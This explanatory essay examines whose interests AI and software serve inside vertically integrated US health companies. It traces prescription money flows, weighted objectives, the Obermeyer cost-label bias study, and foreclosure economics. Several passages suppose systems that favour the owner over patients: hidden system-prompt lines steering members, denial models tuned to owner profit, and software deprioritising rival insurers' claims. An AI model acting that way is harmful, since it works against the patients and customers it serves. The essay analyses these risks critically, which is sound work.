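# Whose objective an AI optimizes inside a vertically integrated firm

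## The parties inside an integrated health company, and where AI makes decisions

A vertically integrated firm owns businesses at successive stages of supply. In American health care, the term usually describes a parent company that owns a health insurer and some of the businesses the insurer pays, such as clinics, surgery centers, pharmacies and the manager of its drug coverage. UnitedHealth Group owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and, under the brand name Optum, medical practices, pharmacies and a software business. CVS Health owns the insurer Aetna, the drug-benefit manager Caremark and a national chain of drugstores.

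These companies use software to make or suggest many decisions, such as whether to approve a treatment or which clinic appears first in a member's search. Some of the software follows fixed rules, some predicts from past records, and some of the newest runs on language models. Each decision moves money among several parties, a few of which have the same owner. A model can therefore be accurate by its builders' measure and still favor one party over another, even if no one in the company has announced that choice. Identifying which party a decision favors requires knowing who pays whom.

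### The parties

The patient, whom insurers call a member, receives the care and pays part of its cost through premiums and copayments. The plan sponsor is the employer, union or government body that a health plan is run for. The insurer collects premiums, signs up doctors and hospitals, and decides which claims to pay. Clinics deliver the care, and pharmacies supply the drugs.

A pharmacy benefit manager, or PBM, runs drug coverage and sits between the insurer and the pharmacy. Guardado (2025), in *Competition in PBM Markets and Vertical Integration of Insurers with PBMs*, a study for the American Medical Association (AMA), divides a PBM's work into five functions. It negotiates rebates with drug manufacturers, assembles a network of pharmacies, processes claims, controls the list of covered drugs (the formulary), and designs copayments that encourage patients to use certain drugs. Some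 insurers do part of this work themselves.

Another party is the common owner, whose shareholders receive the combined profit of all its businesses. A draft brief from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) lists the main pairings of insurer and PBM: Aetna with CVS Caremark, Cigna with Express Scripts, UnitedHealth with Optum Rx, Humana with Humana Pharmacy Solutions, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield plans with Prime.

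### One prescription

In this example, a patient whose employer's plan uses Aetna and Caremark fills a prescription at a CVS drugstore. The amounts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The drugstore sends the claim to Caremark, whose software checks whether the drug is on the plan's list and whether it needs advance approval. The patient pays a $20 copayment at the counter, and Caremark pays the drugstore another $70. The drugstore bought the drug for $60, so it keeps $30. Caremark bills the plan $80 for the $70 it paid the drugstore and keeps the $10 difference, which the trade calls the spread. Later the manufacturer pays Caremark a $25 rebate in return for a good place on the drug list. Caremark passes $20 of it to the plan and keeps $5.

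The plan has paid $60 net, the drugstore has made $30, and Caremark has made $15. Real contracts vary a lot, and some leave the PBM no spread. It is often hard to find out how much of the rebate reaches the plan because, as Guardado notes, rebates are confidential.

If the patient had gone to an independent pharmacy, the $30 would have left the group. So the owner has a reason to send patients to its own pharmacies, and Caremark has a way to do it. *Disintegration* (Fein, 2026) describes Caremark's Maintenance Choice program, which originally let patients on long-term medication fill their prescriptions at a CVS drugstore or through Caremark's mail pharmacy. That shifted an unknown number of prescriptions away from other retail pharmacies. The program now also includes Costco and Kroger, which Fein takes as evidence that it never needed common ownership.

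### Who bears the claims

How much CVS Health as a whole makes on that prescription depends on whose money pays the claim. In a fully insured plan, the insurer charges a premium, typically fixed for a year, and bears the cost of care. In a self-funded plan, the employer bears that cost and pays the insurer a fee to administer the plan. UnitedHealthcare sells both kinds to employers, according to UnitedHealth Group's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). In the data behind Guardado's study, 47 percent of members are in fully insured plans and 53 percent are in self-funded ones.

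The numbers above give the following gain or loss for the owner on the one prescription, excluding the premium or fee it has already collected.

| Plan | Filled at the owner's drugstore | Filled at an independent pharmacy | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully insured | −$15 | −$45 | $0 |
| Self-funded | +$45 | +$15 | $0 |

In the insured plan, the group spends $60 on the drug and takes in $20 from the patient and $25 from the manufacturer. Every other payment moves between its own businesses and cancels out. In the self-funded plan, the employer's $60 is revenue from outside the group.

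Using its own drugstore is worth $30 to the owner under either plan, but refusing the prescription saves the owner money on the insured plan and loses it money on the self-funded one. An approval model tuned only to the owner's profit on each claim would therefore favor refusal under the insured plan and approval under the self-funded one, even if the two patients differed only in their employers' contracts. If Caremark billed the plan $10 more, the owner would gain nothing on the insured plan and $10 on the self-funded one.

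This is one claim in isolation. A patient who goes without a drug may cost more later, and an employer that dislikes its bills can change administrators. Employers can also buy drug coverage separately from medical coverage. Guardado reports that this is the case for about 65 percent of members in self-funded plans and 10 percent in fully insured plans. The insurer's sister PBM then gets the business only if it also wins the drug contract.

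A federal rule complicates the insured case by setting a minimum medical loss ratio (MLR), the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care and quality improvement. The minimum is 80 or 85 percent depending on the market segment, according to Georgetown CHIR's *Implications of Vertical Integration for Patients, Providers, and Employers*. The lower figure applies to individual and small-employer plans, and the higher one to large-employer plans and Medicare's private plans. On $1,000 of premium, a large-employer insurer must spend at least $850 on care and quality improvement, which leaves at most $150 for overhead and profit. An insurer that falls short must pay back the difference. The rule doesn't cover self-funded plans, which pay no premium. It also limits only the insurance business, as the Center for American Progress, a think tank that argues for tighter regulation, points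 out. Money that an insurer pays to a clinic its parent owns can therefore count as care even when part of it becomes the parent's profit.

The payment rules of government programs can discourage an integrated company from favoring its own products. The large PBMs have affiliates that sell private-label biosimilars, which are near-copies of expensive biological drugs. Novotny and Platt (2026), in *The Private Label Biosimilar Paradox in Medicare Part D*, report that in early 2026 no plan in Part D, Medicare's drug program, covered the CVS-labeled version of ustekinumab, an immune-system drug, and only 0.4 percent of UnitedHealth's plans covered Optum's version. They attribute the low coverage, even by sister insurers, to a redesign of Part D that made such products potentially less profitable there than in employer plans. Other causes are possible, but the case is a reason not to assume that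 an owner always gains by favoring what it owns.

### One clinic visit

Suppose a retiree in a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan visits an Optum clinic. The government pays this private plan a monthly amount for each member. Three things at the visit affect the income of the company that owns both the plan and the clinic.

A clinic's financial interest in providing care depends on how it is paid. According to UnitedHealth Group, Optum Health, the division that runs the clinics, sometimes charges a fee for each service and sometimes takes a monthly premium and responsibility for the patient's health costs. Under the per-service fee, an extra scan adds to the clinic's revenue and the insurer's costs. Under the monthly premium, the clinic pays for the scan from its own budget, so it saves money by not doing it.

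The doctor also records diagnoses. Medicare pays a plan more for members in worse health, so a newly recorded chronic condition can raise the insurer's future income even if the treatment stays the same. Premiums from the federal agency that runs Medicare made up 44 percent of UnitedHealth's revenue in 2025.

Finally, the doctor may refer the patient for further care, such as minor surgery. If Optum owns the surgery center, the facility's fee stays in the group. Rosenthal (2026), in *The Market Forces Quietly Adding Thousands to Patient Bills*, describes an Ohio patient who had arranged to have a polyp removed in a doctor's office for about $3,000. The day before, the office told her the procedure had to be done in a surgery center with the same owner as the practice, and the bill came to around $6,000. That owner was a hospital system, and no algorithm appears in the story, but a referral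 model trained on such a practice's records would learn to treat the surgery center as the normal choice.

### How much of the business is internal

In the AMA's data for 2023, 77 percent of people in drug plans had an insurer that shared an owner with its PBM. Guardado counted a member if the insurer and PBM had a common owner for at least four of the five PBM functions, and the data leave out employers that buy drug coverage separately. The AMA's *Competition in healthcare research* reports 72 percent for 2022 and 69 percent for 2024. Such a large rise and fall within two years probably results partly from how the data classify insurers. Roughly seven in ten is a reasonable working figure.

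*Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance* (Frank and Peterson, 2026), a Brookings Institution analysis, gives the most detailed account of how money moves inside vertically integrated insurers. It lists the subsidiaries of five large insurers and traces the payments among them. A trade-press summary of the analysis, Becker's *5 insurers, $1.3 trillion, and the ASCs they own*, reports that UnitedHealth has more than 2,000 subsidiaries and that the five insurers together have 126 million members.

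About 62 percent of Optum's revenue in 2025 came from within UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth's *Segment Financial Information* reports $168.0 billion from affiliated customers and $100.9 billion from outside ones. The share was similar in each part of Optum, at 63 percent for Optum Health, 63 percent for the PBM Optum Rx, and 67 percent for Optum Insight, the software and data business. These revenue shares are a poor guide to which businesses earn the profit, because a PBM spends most of its revenue on drugs.

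CVS's Caremark, by contrast, does most of its business with outside clients. Becker's reports that $45.6 billion of Caremark's $181.1 billion in revenue, about a quarter, came from related CVS businesses. At Elevance, another large insurer, the health services arm gets 75 percent of its revenue from within the group.

UnitedHealth is usually said to have about 90,000 doctors, but most of them are affiliated with the company rather than employed by it. Andrew Witty, then chief executive, said that Optum employed "just under 10,000" doctors and had another 80,000 affiliated with it, according to Healthcare Dive. An affiliated doctor may belong to an independent practice under contract, over which the owner has much less control. Optum's share of care also varies by location. Becker's *Insurers' physician ownership*, again drawing on the Brookings analysis, puts its share of primary care visits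 in 2023 at 2.7 percent nationally but 44.9 percent in Snohomish County, Washington. A model that steers patients toward Optum clinics therefore matters more in Snohomish than the national figure would suggest.

CVS Health, one of these groups, announced on November 4, 2026 that it will split in two by the first half of 2028. Steinzor (2026) reports in *CVS Health to Split Retail Pharmacy From Aetna, Caremark by 2028* that Aetna, Caremark and the Oak Street clinics will stay together, and about 9,000 drugstores will leave. Specialty pharmacy, which handles the most expensive drugs, will stay with the insurer, according to Fein. After the split, the ordinary prescription traced above will pass between two companies, but a prescription for a specialty drug may stay within one.

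### Where models make decisions

Software can bias the outcome at several points in these flows. The last column gives one way the owner could gain, but it is not evidence that any particular model works that way.

| Decision | What the model produces | A possible gain for the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage review | Whether a requested treatment meets the plan's rules | Fewer claims to pay, in insured plans |
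| Discharge prediction | How long a patient will need nursing-home care | Shorter stays to pay for |
| Drug lists | Which of several similar drugs gets the best terms | Larger rebates, or sales of its own label |
| Referrals | Which doctor, surgery center or pharmacy to suggest | Fees that stay in the group |
| Diagnosis coding | Which conditions a medical record supports | Higher Medicare payments |
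| Member assistants | What to tell a member and where to send them | Any of the above, plus fewer calls to staff |

Outsiders know much more about some of these decisions than others. Patients' families have challenged UnitedHealth's discharge prediction tool, nH Predict, in court. For coverage review, Elevance has a platform called Health OS that links patient records to approval requests. According to Becker's *How AI is turning UnitedHealth, CVS and Elevance into software companies*, Elevance credits the platform with cutting denials caused by missing information by nearly 70 percent. Patients benefit if that figure holds up, but it doesn't show what happens to requests whose paperwork is complete. Drug lists and referrals are the hardest to examine because patients see only the result, such as a copayment or a provider's name at the top of a page.

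Member assistants are spreading quickly. UnitedHealth told investors in January 2025 that calls to customer service had fallen 10 percent in a year as members moved to its app and other digital tools, Fortune (2025) reported. In 2026 CVS announced Health100, a platform it is building with Google Cloud on Google's Gemini models. CVS describes it as open to consumers whatever insurer, pharmacy or PBM they use. While CVS also owns Aetna and Caremark, it might have reason to make the assistant favor them. In the coming split, Health100 will go with the drugstores to a company that mainly sells prescriptions, so the same software could serve a different interest.

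Providers and insurers both use AI in diagnosis coding. In Marketplace's *People lost insurance. UnitedHealth's profits rose* (2026), health finance professor JB Silvers says that providers change patient codes to get more money from insurers and that insurers now do the reverse. Whether an integrated owner benefits from a more serious code depends on the document. On an outside hospital's claim, a more serious code can raise what the owner's insurer owes, while in a Medicare Advantage member's record, a more serious diagnosis can raise what the government pays the insurer.

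Optum Insight sells hospitals and doctors "revenue cycle management", which helps them get bills paid, and sells health plans "payment integrity" services, which check those bills. In May 2025 Optum launched an AI billing platform for providers, Optum Integrity One, and in June it launched a marketplace of AI tools for providers, insurers and developers. Becker's reports that UnitedHealth is spending about $1.5 billion on AI, a third of it to turn Optum Insight into an AI-first software firm. Optum's parent, UnitedHealth, also owns an insurer. A hospital that buys Optum's billing software probably bills that insurer, and a health plan that buys Optum's claim-checking software may compete with it. Neither customer can easily tell from the product alone whether the shared ownership affects what the software recommends.

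## What it means for a model to serve someone's objective

Knowing who gains from a recommendation doesn't settle whose interest the software serves. Suppose a company's software keeps sending patients to the company's own pharmacy. The company earns the same money whether someone instructed the software to favor the company, the software learned the pattern from old records, or the pharmacy is the closest one.

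A model's specified objective is the quantity that someone built or instructed it to maximize or predict, such as a patient's medical costs next year. Its revealed objective is the weighting of interests that best explains the decisions it makes once deployed. An implicit weight is how much one party's gain counts relative to another's in those decisions, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The more weight a party's gain has, the more the model serves that party.

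A system's objective is separate from what its designers intended. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), which compares earlier technologies that promised to act for their users, discusses YouTube's switch around 2011–2012 from clicks to watch time as the main target of its recommendations. One explanation is that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that viewers liked a video. Another is that longer viewing meant more advertising. Both may be true, and the specified objective is watch time either way. The revealed objective becomes visible when viewers' interests conflict with YouTube's, for example with a video that people watch to the end and later regret. If the system keeps recommending such videos, viewers' considered judgment has little weight in its objective, whatever the engineers intended.

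A party can benefit from a decision even if its interests had no weight in it. If a tool always picks the nearest pharmacy, and that is often a CVS, CVS benefits. But the tool would pick the same location even if CVS sold the store, so the benefit is a side effect. The owner's gain has weight only if changing that gain, with everything that matters to the other parties held fixed, would change the choice.

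This distinction becomes less clear when managers notice a side effect and keep it for the revenue. If they try five versions of a tool and keep the one that earns the most, they have given weight to the owner's gain, even though none of the versions has a field for it.

### The decision as a weighted sum

Take a system that has to choose between options A and B. For each party, work out how much better or worse off it would be under A, and call that its gain, g. Multiply each gain by a weight, w, and add up the results:

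S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

The system picks A if S is above zero and B if S is below zero. This formula is meant to describe a model's choices, much as an economist infers a shopper's preferences from what the shopper buys. Few models contain such a formula. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles S without changing its sign.

In this invented example, a patient in a self-funded plan needs a drug that any pharmacy can buy for $300. The owner's pharmacy charges the employer $900 and the patient a $90 copay, and delivers in five days. An independent pharmacy charges the employer $500 and the patient a $50 copay, and delivers in two days. Each day of waiting costs the patient $20 in discomfort and missed work.

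| Party | Independent pharmacy | Owned pharmacy | Gain from moving to the owned pharmacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | $0 | $990 − $300 = $690 | +$690 |
| Employer | −$500 | −$900 | −$400 |
| Patient | −$50 − $40 = −$90 | −$90 − $100 = −$190 | −$100 |
| Independent | $550 − $300 = $250 | $0 | −$250 |
| Sum | | | −$60 |

The owner gains every extra dollar that the employer and patient pay and every dollar that the independent loses, so the money cancels out. The net loss is the $60 that waiting three more days costs the patient.

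The choice depends on whose gains count. In the next table, each party has a weight of either one or zero.

| Whose gains count | S | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four parties | −60 | Independent |
| Only the owner | +690 | Owned |
| Only the employer and the patient | −500 | Independent |
| Everyone except the patient | +40 | Owned |
| Everyone except the independent | +190 | Owned |
| Everyone except the employer | +340 | Owned |

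Small changes in the weights can flip the result. With all weights starting at one, the owned pharmacy wins if the owner's weight rises by 9 percent, the employer's falls below 0.85, or the patient's falls below 0.4.

Leaving a party out gives it a weight of zero, and leaving out any one of the three losers reverses the choice. The independent pharmacy is the easiest to forget, because few people would expect a drug plan's software to count an outside pharmacy's profits. But if the software counts the owner's profit and ignores the rival's, it treats a dollar moved from the rival to the owner as a new dollar. A designer can avoid this by leaving out both pharmacies' profits. The software then counts only the effects on the employer and the patient, and the independent wins easily.

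A system can also leave out part of a party's loss. If the data have no field for delivery time, the patient's recorded loss falls from $100 to $40 and the four gains sum to zero. Any extra weight on the owner, however small, then determines the system's choice.

The formula puts a dollar value on discomfort, which people will dispute, and it handles absolute rules badly, such as a rule never to delay an urgent drug. Each choice shows only whether S was above or below zero, so estimating the weights takes many decisions.

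### Recommender systems with several stakeholders

Computer scientists who build recommender systems, the software that ranks products, videos or hotels for a user, call this problem multistakeholder recommendation. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) defines a recommender as a function that takes a user, an item and data on past interactions, and returns a score for ranking the item. In a user-oriented system, the score predicts how much the user will like the item. In a multistakeholder system, the ranking depends on more than users' preferences.

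Research on recommender systems usually distinguishes consumers, item providers, and the platform. *Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems* (2019) treats the platform as a party with its own interests and examines how to build its preferences into the recommendations. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, gives the example of hotel booking, in which guests want a good room, property owners pay the site a commission on each booking, and the site has its own business goals. The survey also covers research on "price and profit aware" recommenders, which directly take the seller's earnings into account.

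An integrated health company doesn't fit these categories neatly. The owner is both the platform and one of the competing providers. The employer, which loses the most in the pharmacy example, is not a consumer, a provider or the platform.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) offers a procedure for finding the third parties a platform affects. Evaluators first ask the people behind the platform, who are likely to know the most about them, and then ask providers and consumers who else is affected upstream and downstream. This seems sensible when the platform wants the evaluation. In a dispute over self-dealing, though, evaluators would be starting with the people who have the most reason to leave someone out.

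### The training label: predicted cost in place of medical need

Engineers in this research set the weights on purpose, but in practice weights often enter a system through choices that look purely technical, such as the choice of training label (the quantity in past records that a model learns to predict). The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, advises teams to define an ideal target before they work with any data, because that target "embodies our value system".

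The best-known example is a tool from UnitedHealth's Optum. Health systems used it to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The software automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

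The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the tool's specified objective was to predict total medical spending in the following year. It did that well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Yet at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

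The reason is that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to lower trust, how doctors treat Black patients, and barriers such as transportation. Illness that led to less spending therefore counted for less in the score, even though race was not an input. A simulation that removed the health gap between Black and white patients with the same score raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

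The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients that each model put at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
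| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three could seem like reasonable measures of who needs help, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first measure to the last.

Doctors' judgment had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2 percent. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrollment rates, would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

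This is strong evidence that a label can carry weights that no one chose, but it isn't evidence that Optum's owner biased the tool in its own favor. Cost was the standard label across the industry, and nonprofit hospitals and government agencies used similar models. The program was partly meant to save money, so predicting cost suited anyone paying for the care, whether or not they owned an insurer.

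Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

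New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the tool or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. When the study came out, UnitedHealth had said that the study validated the model as "highly predictive of cost", and that the score was only one of many factors hospitals should consider. UnitedHealth was right on the first point, but it was defending the specified objective, while the regulators were objecting to the revealed one.

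The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later issued a rule, in April 2024, against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", and the ban took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). The regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires health organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability. That duty would have covered Optum's tool, which used age and sex, but a check for race among its inputs would have found nothing.

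KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (October 2026) described a new HHS rule under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programs. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning the unequal effects of a practice that looks neutral, to establish discrimination under that law. A skewed label is a disparate impact problem. The ban on discriminatory tools rests on a different law, and it isn't yet clear how the new rule affects that ban.

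### Other places where weights enter

The same instruction can lead to different choices depending on which cost is recorded in the data, so the outcome can be settled before any model runs. Suppose a company tells its software to choose the cheaper pharmacy in the example above. If the cost field holds what the employer pays, the software compares $900 at the owned pharmacy with $500 at the independent and picks the independent. If the field holds what the group pays outsiders to obtain the drug, the software compares $300 paid to a wholesaler with $500 paid to the independent and picks the owned pharmacy.

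A model's choice also depends on which options it is given. Gamba and colleagues describe how large recommender systems first retrieve a set of candidates and then rank them, and outsiders can't inspect either step. If the independent pharmacy never makes the list, a ranking model that gives no weight to the owner's interests will still choose the owned pharmacy. An auditor who examined only the ranking model would find nothing wrong. The company might have a good reason for the short list, such as a contract that covers only certain pharmacies, so the auditor would also need to know who drew it up and why.

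An approval threshold sets an exchange rate between the payer's money and the patient's benefit. Say a treatment costs the plan $1,000, and is worth $10,000 to a patient who needs it and nothing to one who doesn't. If the plan's money and the patient's benefit count equally, the plan should approve the treatment whenever the chance that the patient needs it is above 10 percent, since a tenth of $10,000 is $1,000. If the software approves only above 50 percent, a dollar of the plan's money counts as much as five dollars of benefit to the patient. A more accurate model would estimate the chance of need better but would not change that exchange rate.

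A company that deploys a language model can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users usually don't see. A line such as "suggest our home delivery service first" gives weight to the owner's interests without retraining the model, and the company can change it in minutes. Researchers have tested how far models follow such instructions against the user's interests.

Finally, weights can come from the targets set for the staff who use the output. If a call center's bonuses depend on how many patients move to the owned pharmacy, its workers have a reason to push the suggestions that help them reach the target and skip the others. The company's decisions then favor the owner even if the software's suggestions don't.

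### A forecast that becomes a target

Staff targets raise a hard case for the definition, because a model that only makes forecasts doesn't seem to serve anyone. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will need in a nursing home after they leave the hospital, and its specified objective is accuracy. It predicts 20 days for each of five patients, who turn out to need 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26 days. The average is 20, so the forecast favors neither the insurer nor the patients. If the nursing home uses the forecast only to plan its beds, each patient stays as long as they need, for a total of 100 days.

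Now the insurer's managers tell staff to stop paying once a patient reaches the forecast. The stays become 14, 17, 20, 20 and 20 days, a total of 91. The insurer saves nine days of payment, all taken from the two patients who needed the most care. A nursing home that earns money by the day could use the same forecast as a minimum stay, and the total would rise to 109 days.

The model is identical in all three situations. It makes no decisions by itself, so it has a specified objective but no revealed one. The insurer's whole system, made up of the forecast, the managers' rule and the staff who apply it, does make decisions, and they favor the insurer. The rule's one-sidedness shows this, because managers who only wanted stays to be predictable would worry as much about patients who left early as about those who stayed late.

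When the bias lies entirely in how people use a model, it is more precise to say that the system serves the insurer than that the model does. The managers' rule is what would have to change, but that doesn't excuse a vendor who sells the forecast knowing how the insurer will use it.

The forecast and the rule don't stay separate if the company retrains the model on its own records. The shortened stays average 18.2 days, so that becomes the next forecast. If staff enforce it on five similar patients, the average falls to 17.1 days. Each further round brings the average closer to 14 days, the time the healthiest patient needs. The model's measured error keeps shrinking because staff are making the stays match the forecasts.

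Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that the usual way of training models misses effects like this because it uses a fixed dataset and ignores how the model changes the world it predicts. They propose modeling the software and its users as linked systems, each taking the other's output as an input. A related framework, performative prediction, studies how a prediction changes the population it describes. In the nursing-home example, the training labels reflect the managers' preference after the first retraining. If the managers then dropped the rule, the forecast would still be too low until records of longer stays replaced the old ones.

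## Does common ownership align interests? Joint profit and foreclosure

In the nursing-home example, the insurer saved money by cutting nine days of care, and the nursing home lost the revenue. Suppose the insurer pays $400 a day and the nursing home spends $300 of it on the patient. A separate insurer saves $3,600 from the cut. If one company owns both businesses, the payments cancel out and it saves only the $2,700 that the care would have cost. It still gains by ending the two sickest patients' stays early, but it gains $900 less because it also bears the nursing home's lost profit.

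The standard defense of vertical integration generalizes this effect:

1. Separate companies ignore what their decisions cost each other.
2. A common owner collects both companies' profits, so it has a reason to count those costs.
3. The owner's managers and software act on that reason and maximize joint profit, the combined profit of all its businesses.
4. Decisions that raise joint profit in this way also bring customers lower prices or better service.

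If all of this holds, a model that maximizes joint profit will do better for customers than separate companies' models would, even though it gives no weight to customers' gains. A common owner clearly has a reason to count both profits, but whether its divisions act on that reason, and whether customers benefit when they do, varies by market.

### Two markups or one

The clearest support for the argument is double marginalization, in which two companies in a supply chain each add a markup and push the final price above the level that would maximize their joint profit.

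Suppose a manufacturer makes a product for $20 a unit and sells it through a retailer whose only cost is the wholesale price. Neither has competitors. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the retail price and Q is the number of units sold, so buyers take 20 units at $80 and 40 units at $60.

If the companies are separate, the manufacturer charges a wholesale price w, and the retailer chooses Q to maximize its own profit, (100 − Q − w)Q. Selling one more unit adds about 100 − 2Q to the retailer's revenue and w to its costs, so it stops at Q = (100 − w)/2. The manufacturer can foresee this, so it chooses w to maximize (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which peaks halfway between 20 and 100, at w = 60. The retailer then sells 20 units at $80. The manufacturer earns $40 per unit, or $800 in total, and the retailer earns $20 per unit, or $400 in total.

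A company that owns both businesses maximizes (100 − Q − 20)Q. It sells 40 units at $60 and earns $1,600. In the table below, the buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid. The last column shows what would happen if the product sold at cost.

| | Separate companies | One owner | Sold at cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail price | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 | 80 |
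| Companies' total profit | $1,200 | $1,600 | $0 |
| Buyers' gain | $200 | $800 | $3,200 |
| Total | $1,400 | $2,400 | $3,200 |

The separate retailer charges too much because it ignores the $40 the manufacturer loses with each forgone sale. Common ownership raises the weight on the manufacturer's profit in the pricing decision from zero to one.

A contract could do the same without a merger. If the manufacturer sold at $20 a unit and charged the retailer a fixed fee of between $800 and $1,200, the retailer would choose a price of $60 and both companies would be at least as well off as before. So the defense works best in industries, such as pay television, where companies don't write these contracts. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that distributors mostly pay channels per subscriber and that fixed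 fees are rare.

### The case for coordinated care

A version of the argument applies to drug coverage. In the prescription traced earlier, Caremark kept a $10 spread and $5 of the rebate. An insurer loses that money to an outside PBM but keeps it if it owns the PBM. *Disadvantaging Rivals* (Alpert, Gray and Sood, 2024) lists among the possible benefits of integration that the insurer gets the full rebates and discounts and that its PBM has a reason to lower the insurer's total drug costs.

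The case is stronger for medical care, where one business can spend money to prevent a cost that falls on another. Suppose a clinic could have a nurse call patients after they leave the hospital. The calls cost $300 per patient. For every 20 patients called, they prevent one readmission that would cost the insurer $12,000, so they save the insurer an average of $600 per patient. A clinic that charges by the visit would pay for the calls and see none of the savings. A company that owns both the clinic and the insurer would come out $300 ahead per patient, and some patients would avoid a hospital stay. A model could improve on this by combining the clinic's records with the insurer's claims to find the patients most likely to need the calls.

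Here the owner and the patient want the same thing, even if the patient doesn't compare prices. But if the calls prevented only one readmission in 50, they would save the owner $240 and cost $300. A model that maximized joint profit would drop them, however much they reassured patients or eased their pain. In a self-funded plan, the employer would collect the savings, so the owner would have little reason to make the calls unless the employer paid for them. An insurer can also encourage independent clinics to prevent readmissions by paying them a monthly premium and making them responsible for patients' costs.

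### Customers are not owners

In the table, integration leaves buyers $600 better off, although the merged company gives their gains no weight. The company lowers the price because selling more units earns it more money. By the definition in the previous section, the buyers' gain is a side effect and depends on their buying more when the price falls. The company still charges three times what the product costs to make.

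Health insurance weakens that response. Suppose the product is a drug and patients pay a flat $20 copay whatever its price. They will take 80 units whether the price is $80 or $60, so the price cut that made sense before would now cost the company $1,600 and bring no new sales. Bargaining by whoever pays the rest of the bill keeps the price down. If that payer is an insurer with the same owner as the seller, the two sides of the bargain are divisions of one company.

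Patients in such a company's insured plans could still benefit through lower premiums, but only if insurers compete enough to make the owner pass on its savings. Integration can itself weaken that competition.

### When the owner supplies its rivals

A company forecloses rivals when it uses its control over one stage of supply to deny those at another stage customers or inputs, or to worsen their terms. A PBM whose owner also has an insurer could charge other insurers more or serve them badly, which economists call input foreclosure. In customer foreclosure, an insurer moves its members to its own PBM, and independent PBMs lose the chance to compete for them.

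An invented example shows how worse service can be profitable. A PBM earns $4 a month on each of an outside insurer's 1,000 members. It starts processing that insurer's claims more slowly, and 100 frustrated members leave for other insurers. An independent PBM would lose $400 a month and have a reason to speed up again. But if the PBM's owner also has an insurer that earns $50 a month per member, and 40 of the 100 join it, the owner loses $400 a month and gains $2,000. Slow service is profitable for the owner as long as more than eight of the 100 switch to its insurer.

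Software that learned from joint profit how to assign staff to claims would tend to put the outside insurer's claims last. It would not need an instruction to harm a rival, because the $2,000 would appear in its data like any other profit. The software would be doing what step three of the earlier argument requires.

The outside insurer's main protection is its ability to leave. If it took all 1,000 members to another PBM, the owner would lose $4,000 a month, more than it gained from the members who switched. An owner that expected this would keep the service fast.

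### Sports channels: savings and foreclosure together

Crawford and colleagues measured both effects in American cable and satellite television from 2000 to 2010, using regional sports networks, which show local teams' games. Cable companies owned some of these networks, and their satellite competitors wanted to carry them too. Federal rules generally required the owners to supply rivals on fair terms, but a loophole exempted channels that sent their signal over the ground. In Philadelphia and San Diego, cable companies used the loophole to keep local sports channels off satellite.

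Crawford and colleagues built a model of what households watch, which service they buy, what distributors charge and how distributors bargain with channels. They fitted it to data on almost 7,000 combinations of market and year. Most such models assume that a merged company maximizes joint profit, but Crawford and colleagues estimated how far it does. They could do this because cable companies carried their own sports channels more often than the cable business's profits alone would justify.

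The study found that a distributor counts each dollar of its own channel's profit as about 79 cents when it sets prices and chooses which channels to carry. In the manufacturer example, a retailer with that weight, facing the same $60 wholesale price, would charge about $64, most of the way down from $80 to $60. But the channels gave full weight, and perhaps more, to their owners' gains when a rival distributor went without the channel. The company therefore pursued profitable harm to rivals at least as fully as it pursued the savings.

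The researchers then simulated integration for 26 sports channels. With the access rules enforced, integration lowered cable prices by an average of 1.2 percent, or $0.67 a month, and increased how often cable and satellite systems carried the channel by 9.4 percent. The total gain for households and companies together was $0.43 per household per month, about 17 percent of what an average household would pay for such a channel.

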